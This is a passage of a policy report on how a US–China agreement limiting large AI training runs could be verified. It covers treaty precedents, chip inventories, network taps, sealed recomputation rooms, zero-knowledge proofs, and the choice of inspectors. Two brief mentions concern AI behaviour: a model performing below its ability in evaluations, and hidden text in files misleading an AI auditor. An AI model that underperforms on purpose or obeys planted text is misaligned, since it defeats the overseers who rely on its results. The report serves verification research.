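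In the talks on intermediate-range nuclear forces (INF), negotiators kept the rule but changed what inspectors would look at. The missiles' mobile launchers could evade satellites. In the first round, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections of missile facilities at any time and place. Soviet officials feared that inspectors would learn details of Soviet missiles that the treaty didn't cover. American officials eventually concluded that they couldn't accept their own proposal either, because it would expose stealth technology, radar and industrial processes to Soviet inspectors.

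In the second round, from 1985 to 1987, Washington proposed access to a single production site, with a sensor that could identify a banned missile leaving the factory without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that their military was exaggerating the danger of inspections. The two governments signed the treaty in 1987. Leklem and Maheshwari report in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that thirty American inspectors then spent thirteen years beside a missile factory at Votkinsk, watching every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah.

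Another way to narrow a rule is to forbid an action instead of a capability. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war, and their use is much easier to observe than their possession. Vaynman and Volpe suggest this approach for AI but acknowledge that states could respond only after the damage was done. The approach would therefore not suit Daley's rule.

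### Scoring 31 agreements

Case studies can't show whether these patterns are typical. Miars, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification provisions of 31 arms control agreements in a database at the Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, part of Uppsala University. They wanted to know whether states design stronger verification for more dangerous weapons. Their scale runs from 0 to 100 and combines six variables:

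- the number of verification mechanisms
- how deep inspectors' access goes
- whether inspections start automatically or a party can delay or refuse them
- how many phases of a weapon's life the checks cover
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties
- whether the agreement provides for national technical means

The number of mechanisms and the depth of access have the largest weights, at 2.0 each. Automatic inspections and coverage of a weapon's life each have a weight of 1.5, and the other two variables have smaller weights.

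Agreements on high-risk weapons scored 13.97 points more on average than those on low-risk weapons. The nuclear treaties START I (58.69), New START (56.84) and INF (53.74) scored highest, followed by the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran (48.82). But the Biological Weapons Convention scored 18.82, while the Open Skies Treaty, which allows unarmed observation flights, scored 36.47, above the average for high-risk weapons.

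Miars and colleagues conclude that politics explains these exceptions better than danger does. They think the US–Soviet treaties scored well because both sides had the same incentive and ability to demand strong checks, and that agreements among many states tend to have weaker checks. The Iran deal fits this explanation badly because it had several parties and placed its nuclear limits on only one of them.

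The scores describe what agreements provide for, not whether the checks detected cheating or how much information they exposed. An agreement about something that satellites can count needs few provisions, so it may score low without being weak. The data also leave out failed negotiations, where fear of exposure may have mattered most. Miars and colleagues chose the weights themselves during a two-day research event, although their online tool lets readers change them. They report no test of whether a gap of about 14 points could arise by chance among 31 agreements.

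For AI, they expect reporting duties and triggered checks to be more feasible than deep access to models or training data. Daley's design is similar.

### Five objects in the US–China case

Earlier agreements are more helpful for choosing what to inspect than for working out how to inspect it. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Wasil and colleagues, draws on case studies of such agreements but leaves developing robust, adaptable methods for AI to future work.

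*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), examines how to locate AI chips, verify that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirm that evaluations of a model are genuine.

**Chip inventories.** Satellites cannot track individual chips, but monitors can watch the plants that make them. In 2024 the MIRI report put the number of plants producing leading AI chips at fewer than 20. It is also fairly easy to tell from a chip's type and performance whether it belongs on the agreed list. Countries would report where their chips are, and inspectors would visit those locations to look for a random sample.

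Suppose a site declares 10,000 chips but has secretly moved 1% of them elsewhere. If inspectors look for 300 chips chosen at random, the chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%. This check would not find chips that the country never declared. Chips could also leave between visits, so the MIRI report suggests continuous monitoring with cameras. The report cites nuclear treaties as a precedent, and Baker (2023) examines them in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*.

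Counting chips requires no access to code, although it does expose a country's computing capacity and possible targets.

**Data centres** are easier than chips to see from outside, at least when large, but it is hard to tell what they are doing. An American official said similarly in 1967 that intelligence could often locate nuclear plants but could not usually tell what went on inside. Most data centres do little AI work, and some of these run classified government networks. The MIRI report cites an estimate that AI accounted for less than 20% of data centre power use.

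Inspecting every large data centre would expose many secrets that have nothing to do with the rule. The report advises governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military sites. It also recommends tracking chips as the main method and searching for data centres as support. An agreement could help that search by forbidding each side to hide its facilities from the other's satellites. In the Alva Myrdal data, Leklem and Maheshwari found seven bans on concealment and ten on interfering with national technical means, all in two-party treaties like the one Daley proposes.

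Daley's rule concerns **large training runs**, which are hard to distinguish from permitted work. Training usually moves far more data between chips than inference does and uses power in a different pattern, but a state could disguise a run by accepting, for example, a 20% loss of speed.

Records of what the chips did provide stronger proof. Inspectors could check parts of these records by repeating the work on computers that both sides trust. This requires access to code and possibly to the model itself, which the MIRI report says could be among a government's most sensitive secrets. Special devices can reduce the exposure, but not all are ready.

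The records can also be misleading even when nobody is cheating. Developers often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run reported as 10^25 operations may have used 1.5 × 10^25. The agreement would have to specify which figure counts, or a developer could cross the threshold without meaning to.

**Model evaluations** test what a finished model can do, however much compute went into it. Evaluators have to be sure that they are testing the right model, that the tests measure what they should, and that neither the developer's model nor the evaluator's questions leak.

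Reliable measurement is the hardest of these requirements. A developer may conceal what a model can do, or the model may perform below its ability. MIRI's *Summary* of the report, published in March 2026, says AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them. A reassuring test result therefore can't prove that a model lacks a dangerous capability. For Daley's rule, a sudden improvement that no declared run explains would be a reason to investigate, but better algorithms could also cause it.

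**Research activity** is the least visible of the five. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers an agreement that bans some research because better algorithms could undo limits on compute. He cites a study that found that developing about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, took the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

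Some research is easier to notice because it eventually needs more chips, since many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier, few enough for intelligence agencies to watch many of them. Watching them would help less if AI systems took over the research, since AI systems are easier to copy and hide than human experts.

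Scher lists 28 mechanisms in four groups:

- eight for finding secret projects, such as whistleblower schemes, interviews and search warrants
- twelve for monitoring declared organisations, including resident auditors and automated review of code
- five for checking what declared chips are doing
- three for preventing the spread of models, algorithms and data that would help a secret project

He thinks whistleblowers and intelligence are the most promising ways to find secret projects, and automated checks the best way to monitor declared laboratories. He would also have inspectors review the code for large training runs, so that a secret project could not easily use its discoveries on monitored chips.

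Scher warns that governments could misuse some of these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. States may also never use powers they have agreed to. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members request a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, but none has ever done so. Daley's rule does not restrict research, so monitoring researchers would do little to check compliance and would expose valuable secrets.

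### Why compute is becoming a weaker measure

Inspections of chip inventories and training runs both rely on the assumption that dangerous AI requires a great deal of training compute. The MIRI report cites an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. If so, developers could match a model trained with 10^25 operations using about 1.1 × 10^24 operations after two years and 3.7 × 10^23 after three. At the three-year mark, a run that once occupied 10,000 chips for a month would need about 370 of the same chips for the same time.

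The governments could keep lowering the threshold, but more companies and universities would then have to file declarations and admit inspectors. Each year there would be more secrets near what inspectors examine, even though the rule's purpose had not changed.

This is a more serious problem for a cap on training than for Daley's rule. A cap is meant to keep everyone below some level of capability, and that level becomes cheaper to reach each year. Daley's rule gives warning of the most advanced models, which still come from the largest runs when everyone has the same algorithms. But a country that kept a big efficiency gain to itself could reach the frontier without crossing the threshold.

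Developers can also spread a run over several sites. In the report's example, twenty data centres with 5,000 chips each do the work of one with 100,000. Even if this cost 30% more, a government determined to cheat could afford it. Inspectors would then have to account for much smaller sites.

A limit on training does not cover inference, the running of a finished model. Once a model can do useful research, a government could run many copies of it to design better algorithms without starting a training run it would have to declare. Each copy may need few chips, so monitors would have to cover almost every relevant cluster. They would also have to examine what users asked and what the model answered, which would expose far more than a count of chips.

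Inference also makes the inventory harder to define. MIRI reports a growing market for chips specialised for inference. These would probably be inefficient for training, but a determined state might find a way to use them. An agreement that leaves them off its list of covered chips may miss some training capacity, but including them will send inspectors to many more sites that only run models for customers.

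### What each object proves and exposes

For Daley's rule, chip inventories are the best thing to inspect routinely, because inspectors can check them without seeing code. Satellites and intelligence would help show whether an inventory was complete. Inspectors would need to examine a training run only if the declarations did not match the chips' recorded use, or if a new model was much better than the declared runs could explain. As training needs less compute, an agreement will have to rely more on evaluations, which are not yet dependable enough.

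The table compares the five objects. Nobody has measured the losses, so the last column is a judgement based on the secrets each kind of inspection would reveal.

| Object | What inspection proves | What else it reveals | Which party loses more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip inventories | That declared chips are where the country says they are | Total computing capacity and possible targets | The follower, if rivals overestimate its capacity |
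| Data centres | That a site exists, and which chips it holds | Power supply, security, and military or commercial work at the same site | The party that mixes more military and civilian work |
| Large training runs | The size of a run, and whether the developer declared it | Training methods, code and the timing of new models | The leader, whose methods are more worth copying |
| Model evaluations | That a model has certain capabilities, but not that it lacks others | Unreleased capabilities, weaknesses, and what the evaluators fear | Usually the leader, but a follower that has exaggerated its progress also loses |
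| Research activity | That the monitored people and organisations show no sign of forbidden work | Unpublished ideas, research plans and staff communications | The leader, because a rival can copy an idea at little cost |

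## Limiting what inspectors learn

If a country's declarations do not match the recorded use of its chips, inspectors have to examine a training run, and an ordinary examination would expose code, data and training methods. Engineers have proposed checks that would show inspectors only whether the run was what the developer declared. The developer could confirm that the inspectors learned nothing else.

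Daley wants checks to have a property he calls filterability. A filterable check separates the compliance claim from all other information, both technically and in the rules of the body that runs the check. The inspected party must also be able to verify what the other side collected, kept and disclosed, so a promise that inspectors will ignore what they see is not enough. Daley considers it unproven that any design can meet this standard against a hostile state.

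### Following one run through a private check

The most detailed proposal is Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a MIRI working paper from June 2026. Cankaya follows a request that a user sends to a finished model, but most of the steps would be the same for training. Suppose an American laboratory declares a training run of 10^25 operations and China wants to check it.

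Network taps sit on every cable between the laboratory's cluster and the outside world. Each tap copies the traffic, divides it into small groups of packets and computes a hash of each group. A hash is a short code calculated from data. The same data always give the same code, any change gives a different one, and nobody can practically recover the data from the code.

A training run needs one more kind of record. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the developer regularly saves a snapshot of the model and logs the data used between snapshots, so that a checker can repeat any segment of the run. Because the chips in a training run constantly exchange data, the taps have to either surround the whole cluster or sit on the much faster cables inside it. Cankaya thinks tapping those cables would probably be practical only for random samples of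 the traffic.

The hashes leave the data centre through an optical fibre, and both governments store them. The laboratory keeps the underlying data and writes a manifest listing the work that each series of hashes represents. If the laboratory later altered its data, the new version would not match the hashes China already had.

China then picks some hashes at random and sends its choice into a sealed room inside the data centre, over a link that carries signals in one direction only. The laboratory supplies the data behind those hashes. The room holds at least three small groups of computers, one that each government trusts and one that a third party trusts. Each group does the following:

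1. It checks that the data match the hashes and the manifest.
2. It repeats the calculation from one snapshot and compares the result with the next.
3. It checks whether the work complied with the rule.

All the groups must reach the same verdict before anything leaves the room. If they find no problem, the answer can contain only the hashes that China asked about. If they find a problem, the answer can identify the hashes of the suspicious data.

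The laboratory copies everything China receives using a passive splitter, a pair of fused glass fibres that divides a beam of light into two identical signals. It compares the copy with its own calculation to confirm that nothing else left. A device designed to leak information could still hide a message in the timing of the signal or in slight variations in the light. American equipment therefore converts the signal from light to electricity and back, and sends it on in batches or at random times. Another splitter returns a copy to the Chinese device, which can confirm that the Americans did not change the answer.

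Some checks will not give a clear result. If the laboratory cannot produce data that match a hash, it fails the check. If the repeated calculation gives a different result, the cause may be a false declaration or a technical fault, and somebody has to investigate. If the groups of computers disagree, they release no answer. China's computers could cause a disagreement deliberately, and China would learn one bit of information from the failure. The governments would therefore have to agree on how many faults they would tolerate.

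### How many segments to check

Suppose the laboratory divides the record of its run into 100,000 segments of 10^20 operations each. As with the chip inventory, 300 random checks have about a 95% chance of finding a violation if 1% of the segments break the rule. The detection rates in the table come from Cankaya, and the last column applies to this hypothetical run.

| Segments checked | Chance of finding a violation if 1% of segments contain one | Chance if 0.1% contain one | Share of the run repeated |
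|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63.4% | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 25.9% | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63.2% | 1% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95.0% | 3% |

At the chip speed in the earlier examples, 100 chips would need about nine days to repeat 300 segments. Segments a tenth as long would give the same chance of detection in less than a day but would require ten times as many snapshots. At 1 terabyte each, even 100,000 snapshots would fill 100 petabytes, so the laboratory would probably keep fewer and recreate the others on request.

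The 95% figure depends on several assumptions:

- China chooses the segments at random, after the laboratory has fixed its record.
- A check always recognises a violation in the segment it examines. If it did so only half the time, 300 checks would find a violation 78% of the time.
- The record covers everything the chips did.

Sampling cannot reveal work that nobody recorded, so it depends on the taps and on the chip inventory.

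Cankaya points out that the number of checks depends on the share of segments that break the rule, not on the total amount of computing. Under Daley's rule, however, a larger total still requires more checks, because a run at the threshold is a smaller share of it. If a country with a million chips used 10,000 of them for an undeclared month-long run, the run would take up about 0.08% of the year's computing. Inspectors who sampled the whole year's record would need about 3,600 checks for a 95% chance of finding it, and twice as many if the country had two million chips.

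More checks also mean more false alarms. If faults made 0.1% of honest segments fail, 300 checks of a fully compliant run would produce at least one failure 26% of the time. Cankaya wants the parties to test the system for typical errors beforehand and agree on steps for investigating a mismatch until they can attribute it to a fault or to cheating. Each step would probably give the inspectors more information, so a system with many faults would protect secrets badly even if its ordinary answers revealed nothing.

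### Security features in chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check large-scale AI computing, which it calls layers. One uses security features inside AI chips. Two use devices separate from the chips, one with network taps and the other with analogue sensors such as power meters. The other three depend on people and consist of whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature and interviewed 18 experts, and they expect that states will be able to get around the chip features, taps and sensors until research makes substantial progress.

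A chip with the right security features can use a built-in secret key to sign a statement about what it is running, a process called attestation. It could also keep a log of its work for a confidential check. Baker and colleagues think that chips could eventually provide the most precise evidence because they are closest to the computation. Some of these features are already common because they also protect commercial customers, but owners might have to replace older chips that are not secure enough.

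Both governments would have to trust the companies that designed and made the chip. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cloud companies already use attestation to protect customers who share machines, but there is still a substantial, though narrowing, gap between these products and ones that could resist a state with physical access to the chips.

Cankaya advises researchers to give this approach a very low priority. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can sabotage a chip without adding parts or changing its layout, which makes the sabotage nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. AI chips are also among the most complex ever made. Nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival states could both trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

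### Network taps and other sensors

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, design a tap, called a Secure Gateway Device, that neither side has to trust completely. It sits where a data centre's traffic enters and leaves, computes hashes for the inspecting state, and removes places where the data centre's owner could hide a message. It is meant to make it infeasible to get the results of a secret run out unnoticed, though it does not stop the run itself.

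Ordinary data packets contain some randomly generated numbers, which the owner could replace with a coded message. The device overwrites them with random numbers that the two governments generate together. Each government's equipment commits to a number before it receives the other's, and the device combines the two, so neither side controls the result. The device also releases packets on a fixed schedule, which makes it hard to send messages through their timing.

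Each government has to trust its own components, the glass splitters (which it can inspect), and the guards and sensors that ensure information can't leave the building by any other route. Closing off those other routes is difficult because radio signals and power lines could both carry information past the tap. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem outside their design.

Nobody has yet built and tested the whole device. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Stock exchanges and armed forces already use similar taps, and other researchers have built devices that clean traffic at the speed of a typical data-centre link.

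The largest remaining gap is in the output of AI models. When a computer repeats a model's calculation, small rounding differences can change the output, so a checker has to tolerate some deviation. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that an owner could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the fragment of text a model produces at each step. A cluster of 200,000 chips serving customers at full capacity could then leak about 40 million bits a second, enough to send out a 1-terabyte model in under three days. This is their worst case, and a cluster that only trained models would produce far less text. Even so, a tap alone would not give China much assurance about a large commercial data centre.

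The gap would close if checkers could reproduce calculations exactly. Cankaya and colleagues report that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has published software that makes this possible for a leading model, apparently with little loss of speed.

Power meters record only how much electricity the chips use, so they reveal much less about methods than taps do, but they also prove less. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the hidden work that a meter could miss. With only the meter and the declared number format, the limit is 1.16 on the paper's scale. It falls to 0.059, about a twentieth as much, if the checker can also repeat the declared work, read the data that the chips processed and rely on several further assumptions. No checker can do this today, and energy use varies with the chip, its built-in software and its cooling, so measurements on the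 checker's own machines would not carry over exactly to the inspected ones. Reading the data would also bring back the exposure that the meter was supposed to avoid.

Cankaya suggests memory tests as an optional addition. The monitor fills a machine's memory with random data and requests parts of it at unpredictable moments. If the machine returns the correct data fast enough, it has no memory left for hidden work. Filling the main memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, during which they could do nothing else. Experiments on these tests are at an early stage.

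### Repeating the work in a sealed facility

Somebody has to examine the evidence that taps and sensors collect. The sealed room in the declared run is one way to examine it, and nuclear arms control offers precedents. Engineers built systems called CIVET and TRIS that measure radiation from a warhead but show inspectors only a yes-or-no result, because the full measurement could reveal the weapon's design.

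Each government has to trust the computers it brought and the people guarding the room, but not the other side's computers. Cankaya adds a way to use fast commercial chips that neither side trusts. A simple, secure device gives such a chip the inputs of a calculation but not the result that the laboratory claims, so the chip has to do the calculation to produce a matching result.

The room needs stronger protection than the data centre around it because Chinese computers inside it process American secrets. Cankaya thinks even a leak of a few bits could matter. But the room may need only three racks of servers, which are far easier to guard than a whole building. Putting a room in every data centre keeps secrets on site but creates more places to protect, while a single shared facility is easier to guard but requires the laboratory to send its data there.

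The laboratory would also have to log its chip types, its software versions, how it divided the work among chips, and other details that affect rounding. Cankaya argues that the checker's computers could then reproduce each calculation exactly, even on different chips. He has shown this for one small model, using software that he did not design for speed, but no one has demonstrated the complete facility.

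A calculation can show how large a run was, but some rules require a judgement, such as whether a model served a forbidden purpose. An AI system could make such judgements inside the room. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI auditor that reads private files and may answer only "True", "False", "Unsure" or "Error". A choice among four answers conveys at most 2 bits, so the total leak cannot exceed:

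number of questions × log₂(number of possible answers)

With 300 questions, the limit is 600 bits, or 75 bytes. This is far too little to steal a model, but a single bit can reveal whether a laboratory uses a particular training method. The paper shows that someone who can choose the questions freely could extract a secret piece by piece. An agreement therefore has to limit what inspectors may ask as well as how often. Text hidden in the files could also mislead the auditor, which would have to read that text to do its job.

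### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof could make the sealed room unnecessary. As *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) explains, such a proof lets a checker confirm a claim about hidden data without learning anything beyond what the claim reveals. The laboratory might prove that it knows model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and training data that match the recorded hashes, and that training on this data leads from one snapshot to the next. China would check the proof on its own computers, without bringing a device near the data.

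In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article from Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong argues that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. This is true of small calculations, but the computation needed rises steeply with size. Cankaya cites a system called zkLLM, which took 803 seconds on a single A100 to prove one pass of 2,048 tokens through a model with 13 billion parameters. The A100, an older Nvidia chip, can do the calculation itself in under a second.

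Sampling keeps the proving time manageable for a model in use, since one chip could produce 300 such proofs in less than three days. Training is much harder to prove, because each segment of the constructed run contains 10^20 operations, while a pass of that size requires about 5 × 10^13. At the same time per operation, a single A100 would take about 48 years to prove one segment. The parties would need far smaller segments or proofs that require far less computation.

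These proofs also work with whole numbers, while AI chips round their results at each step. Existing systems can prove a close approximation of what the chip did, but proving the exact calculation is an unsolved problem.

A zero-knowledge proof requires both sides to trust the mathematics, the software and the record, but not each other's hardware in a sealed room. The proof can show that a declared segment was genuine, but not that the chips did nothing else, so the taps would still be needed.

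Some information also leaks. The usual systems require the laboratory to publish its model's architecture, such as the number of layers, which a leader may want to keep secret. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a scheme for commercial AI services, lists what it still reveals, including when the provider changes its model, upper limits on size, and declared outages.

### How the designs compare

People are the only source of evidence in the six layers that needs no new technology. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes nearly ready to use, though nobody knows how well they would work against a state that chose loyal staff. Relying on people also gives the least control over which secrets inspectors learn, because an employee who reports a hidden run or answers questions about it may reveal much more than that.

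| Design | What the parties must trust | State of development | Known figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | The designers and manufacturers of the chips | In commercial use, but not secure against states | None for treaty use |
| Network taps | Their own components, the splitters, and guards who ensure that there is no other way out | Parts exist, but the whole device is untested | Worst-case leak of about 40 million bits a second |
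| Power meters | The meters and the checker's assumptions about the work | Research | Limit on hidden work of 1.16, or 0.059 with every restriction |
| Sealed recomputation | Their own computers and the guards | Parts exist, but the whole facility is untested | 300 checks find violations in 1% of segments 95% of the time |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | The mathematics, the software and the original record | Works for single passes through medium-sized models | 803 seconds for one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model |
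| Staff and intelligence | The honesty of witnesses and the skill of agencies | Available now | None |

Shih and colleagues divide verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. In the ordinary sense of these words, oversight would mean people examining sites, records and staff, proof would mean technical evidence that a claim about a computation is true, and infrastructure would mean monitoring built into chips and data centres. They regard the three as complementary. The declared run needs all three, since the taps are infrastructure, repeating a segment provides proof, and guards have to oversee both.

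Cankaya's targets are for the added equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to be ready within weeks or months. Industry leaders want such tools too. In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Amodo is developing some of the monitoring equipment, so it stands to gain from demand for it.

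### When better analysis extracts more secrets

Answers that are harmless individually may be harmful together. Daley's concern that chip reports could reveal a laboratory's development schedule applies here too, and he adds that patterns of outages could show how reliable a country's computers are. *FlashProve-Next* would publish a log of such outages. An analyst could combine these clues with satellite images, job advertisements, scientific papers and chip shipments.

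This starts what Daley calls a feedback loop. A state that fears such analysis restricts the data it provides. The other side becomes less sure that the state is complying and develops better tools to learn more from the remaining data. Those tools also reveal more secrets, so the inspected state plans for the worst and restricts access further, while the other side asks for more. Domestic opponents of the agreement can speed this up by treating any remaining doubt as proof that verification has failed. Better monitoring technology can therefore make an agreement harder to reach.

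In Cankaya's design, both governments keep the hashes, so China could ask about an old segment years later and have it examined in the sealed room with better software. Cankaya counts this as a strength, since a cheat would have to anticipate methods that do not exist yet. But the laboratory would have to accept the risk of questions that nobody can foresee when the governments sign. A time limit on old records and a fixed list of questions would reduce this risk but make some cheating harder to catch.

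To slow the loop, Daley wants the technical secretariat to state what each method can reveal beyond the compliance claim, and to test what it reveals when questions are repeated and results are combined with other data. He mentions recent research that measured and reduced leakage in six limited verification tasks, but he does not think it establishes filterability for a whole agreement that faces a hostile state. He also accepts that some leakage is unavoidable and that no design can limit what intelligence agencies infer from other sources.

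### Whose exposure shrinks and whom the parties must trust

The sealed room and zero-knowledge proofs mainly protect training methods, code and data, so they help the leader most. In the earlier constructed example, if a private check cut the leader's loss from inspections from 1 unit to 0.2, the leader would join once the chance of catastrophe reached about 17%, rather than 29%. In Coe and Vaynman's model, revealing less can likewise make a deal possible where there was none.

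These designs do little to help a follower hide how few chips it has. Inspectors still need the inventory, and the taps and guards show them where the clusters are. No filter can hide the start of a large run either, since the purpose of Daley's rule is to disclose it. If a laboratory shares its cluster with the armed forces, the tap would also record military work, and a random check might bring some of that work into the sealed room.

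Security features in chips reduce what inspectors see, but they give great power to whoever makes the chips. If China used American chips, it would have to trust that the United States had not tampered with them. As China replaced foreign chips with its own, the United States would have to trust the Chinese ones. Some of these features could also block forbidden uses, which would give the supplier even more power.

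Taps and sealed recomputation spread trust more evenly, because each side brings its own devices and watches what the other side's devices send out. They still favour states that can make such devices. Cankaya's rule is that a government should trust a chip to process information only if its own country made and assembled it. The United States and China could probably both meet this standard for simple chips, but most other countries could not. Both governments would also have to believe that whoever supplies the third group of computers in the sealed room is not secretly working for the other.

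## Choosing the inspectors and protecting developers' information

A sealed room can limit what a check on a training run reveals, but people still have to choose the questions, guard the room, visit sites and interview staff. The companies that hold many of the secrets would also do much of this work, as Daley notes, so an inspector has to be acceptable to them as well as to both states.

### Where a developer's information could go

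If a leading American laboratory had to declare its large training runs under Daley's rule, the information could reach its own government, its competitors and the Chinese government, and any of them could pass it on. Nobody has measured these flows of information, so the table assesses each one by judgement.

| Flow | What the recipient learns | Who could exploit it | Why the developer would resist |
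|---|---|---|---|
| Developer to its own government | Planned runs, chip use, dangerous capabilities and security weaknesses | Regulators that want to delay a release, and agencies that want the model for themselves | It fears new restrictions and careless officials |
| Developer to rival developers, through shared auditors, published reports or departing staff | Architecture, training methods and release dates | Competitors, which could copy a method or release a product first | It could lose its commercial lead |
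| Developer to the foreign government, through the joint secretariat | When large runs start, how big they are and where the clusters are | Foreign laboratories, intelligence agencies and armed forces | It risks theft or sabotage and could hardly sue a foreign state |
| Its own government to the foreign government | National chip totals, and whatever officials offer in negotiations | The same foreign bodies | It has no control over what its government trades away |
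| Foreign government to foreign developers | Anything useful from the inspections | Competitors outside the reach of American courts | It would probably never find out |

An American laboratory can protect its secrets better from an American auditor than from a foreign inspector, because it can sign a contract with the auditor and sue if the auditor breaks it. In both cases, its fear of losing secrets is realistic. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) reports that thieves have taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies. It also notes that export controls may forbid a company to show some information to foreign nationals, so an American laboratory might need a change in the law before it could admit a Chinese inspector.

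Competitors could also misuse the inspections. A company could trigger a visit by reporting a rival to the government, either because it suspected an undeclared run or because it wanted to distract the rival before a product launch. The secretariat would need to ask for evidence before acting on such a report.

Evaluators also have secrets to protect from the developer. A company that sees the questions beforehand can train its model to pass the test. Questions about biological weapons may also contain dangerous knowledge.

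### Four kinds of inspector

The inspector could be the rival state, the developer's own government, an international body or a private auditor.

| Inspector | Access | Expertise | Independence from the developer | Risk of leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | Narrow, because the host will refuse more | High, if it has frontier laboratories | Complete | Highest, since it gains from what it learns |
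| Developer's own government | Broad, if the law compels the developer | Uneven, since companies compete for the same experts | Doubtful to the other state, because both may want to hide a run | Moderate, through officials and foreign spies |
| International body | Whatever the treaty grants | Has to be built up | Good, if neither state controls appointments | Moderate, since member states may recruit its staff |
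| Private auditor | Potentially the deepest, but the developer sets the terms | High | Weak where the developer chooses or pays | Mainly to other companies it audits |

The CIA infiltrated UN inspection teams in Iraq, which shows that inspectors from an international body are not automatically safer than inspectors from a rival state. A private auditor may satisfy investors and customers, but the Chinese government would have little reason to believe an American firm hired by an American laboratory.

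*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, examines which inspectors states have chosen in the past. They wrote it at the same April 2026 research event where Miars and colleagues wrote their study, and used the same 31 agreements, which contain 99 verification mechanisms.

In agreements between two parties, the parties inspected each other under 95% of mechanisms (58 of 61). In agreements with more parties, they did so under 53%, while a body created by the treaty was responsible for 26% and an existing outside body for 21%. Institutional bodies account for only about a fifth of all mechanisms, but for 9 of the 13 that deal with challenge inspections. They also tend to have access to wider areas, whereas parties that inspect each other tend to look closely at particular items.

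Chennery and colleagues infer that an institution's credibility matters most when one party suspects another. They recommend starting with bilateral oversight of laboratories by governments while preparing for an international AI inspectorate in the longer term.

The evidence supports part of this. The United States and China would be following precedent if they inspected each other, and Daley's jointly run secretariat would be unusual for a two-party agreement. But the database covers inspections of states, so it cannot show that governments are good at inspecting private laboratories. Its figures, like Miars and colleagues' scores, describe what treaties provide for rather than what inspectors did, and 13 mechanisms is a small sample to generalise from.

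An agreement could use more than one group of inspectors. American auditors would inspect American laboratories in depth, while China would check only the chip inventory and random samples in the sealed room. Suppose the auditors find 90% of violations, but China believes there is a 30% chance that they would conceal one on their government's orders. China would then expect the audit to reveal only 63% of violations. If China's own checks independently find half of the rest, the total rises to about 82%. China's narrow checks are still necessary, but they don't have to find every violation.

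### Embedded evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, proposes a new form of private inspection. He asks every frontier company to give a team of outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. The team would examine training as well as finished models, verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess whether models behave as intended. Amodei's precedent is banking, where regulators sometimes place supervisors among a bank's employees.

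The evaluators are the first step of a three-step plan. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of AI progress. In the third, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any such commitment.

His plan also includes checkpoints that would take effect when a model showed specified dangerous capabilities, the technology analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express. An evaluator inside the company could test for those capabilities during development. Daley's rule instead applies based on the size of the run.

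Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

The arrangement began in October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* described its terms. Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing what they cover.

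Anthropic is developing three tiers of access:

1. Evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at this level.
2. Evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge.
3. Evaluators have access similar to an employee's, with the same publication rights as in the second tier. METR is the only one so far, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

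Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explained that Anthropic withholds its architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share the architecture when the stakes justify it. METR has also separated the team from its other staff, and even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work.

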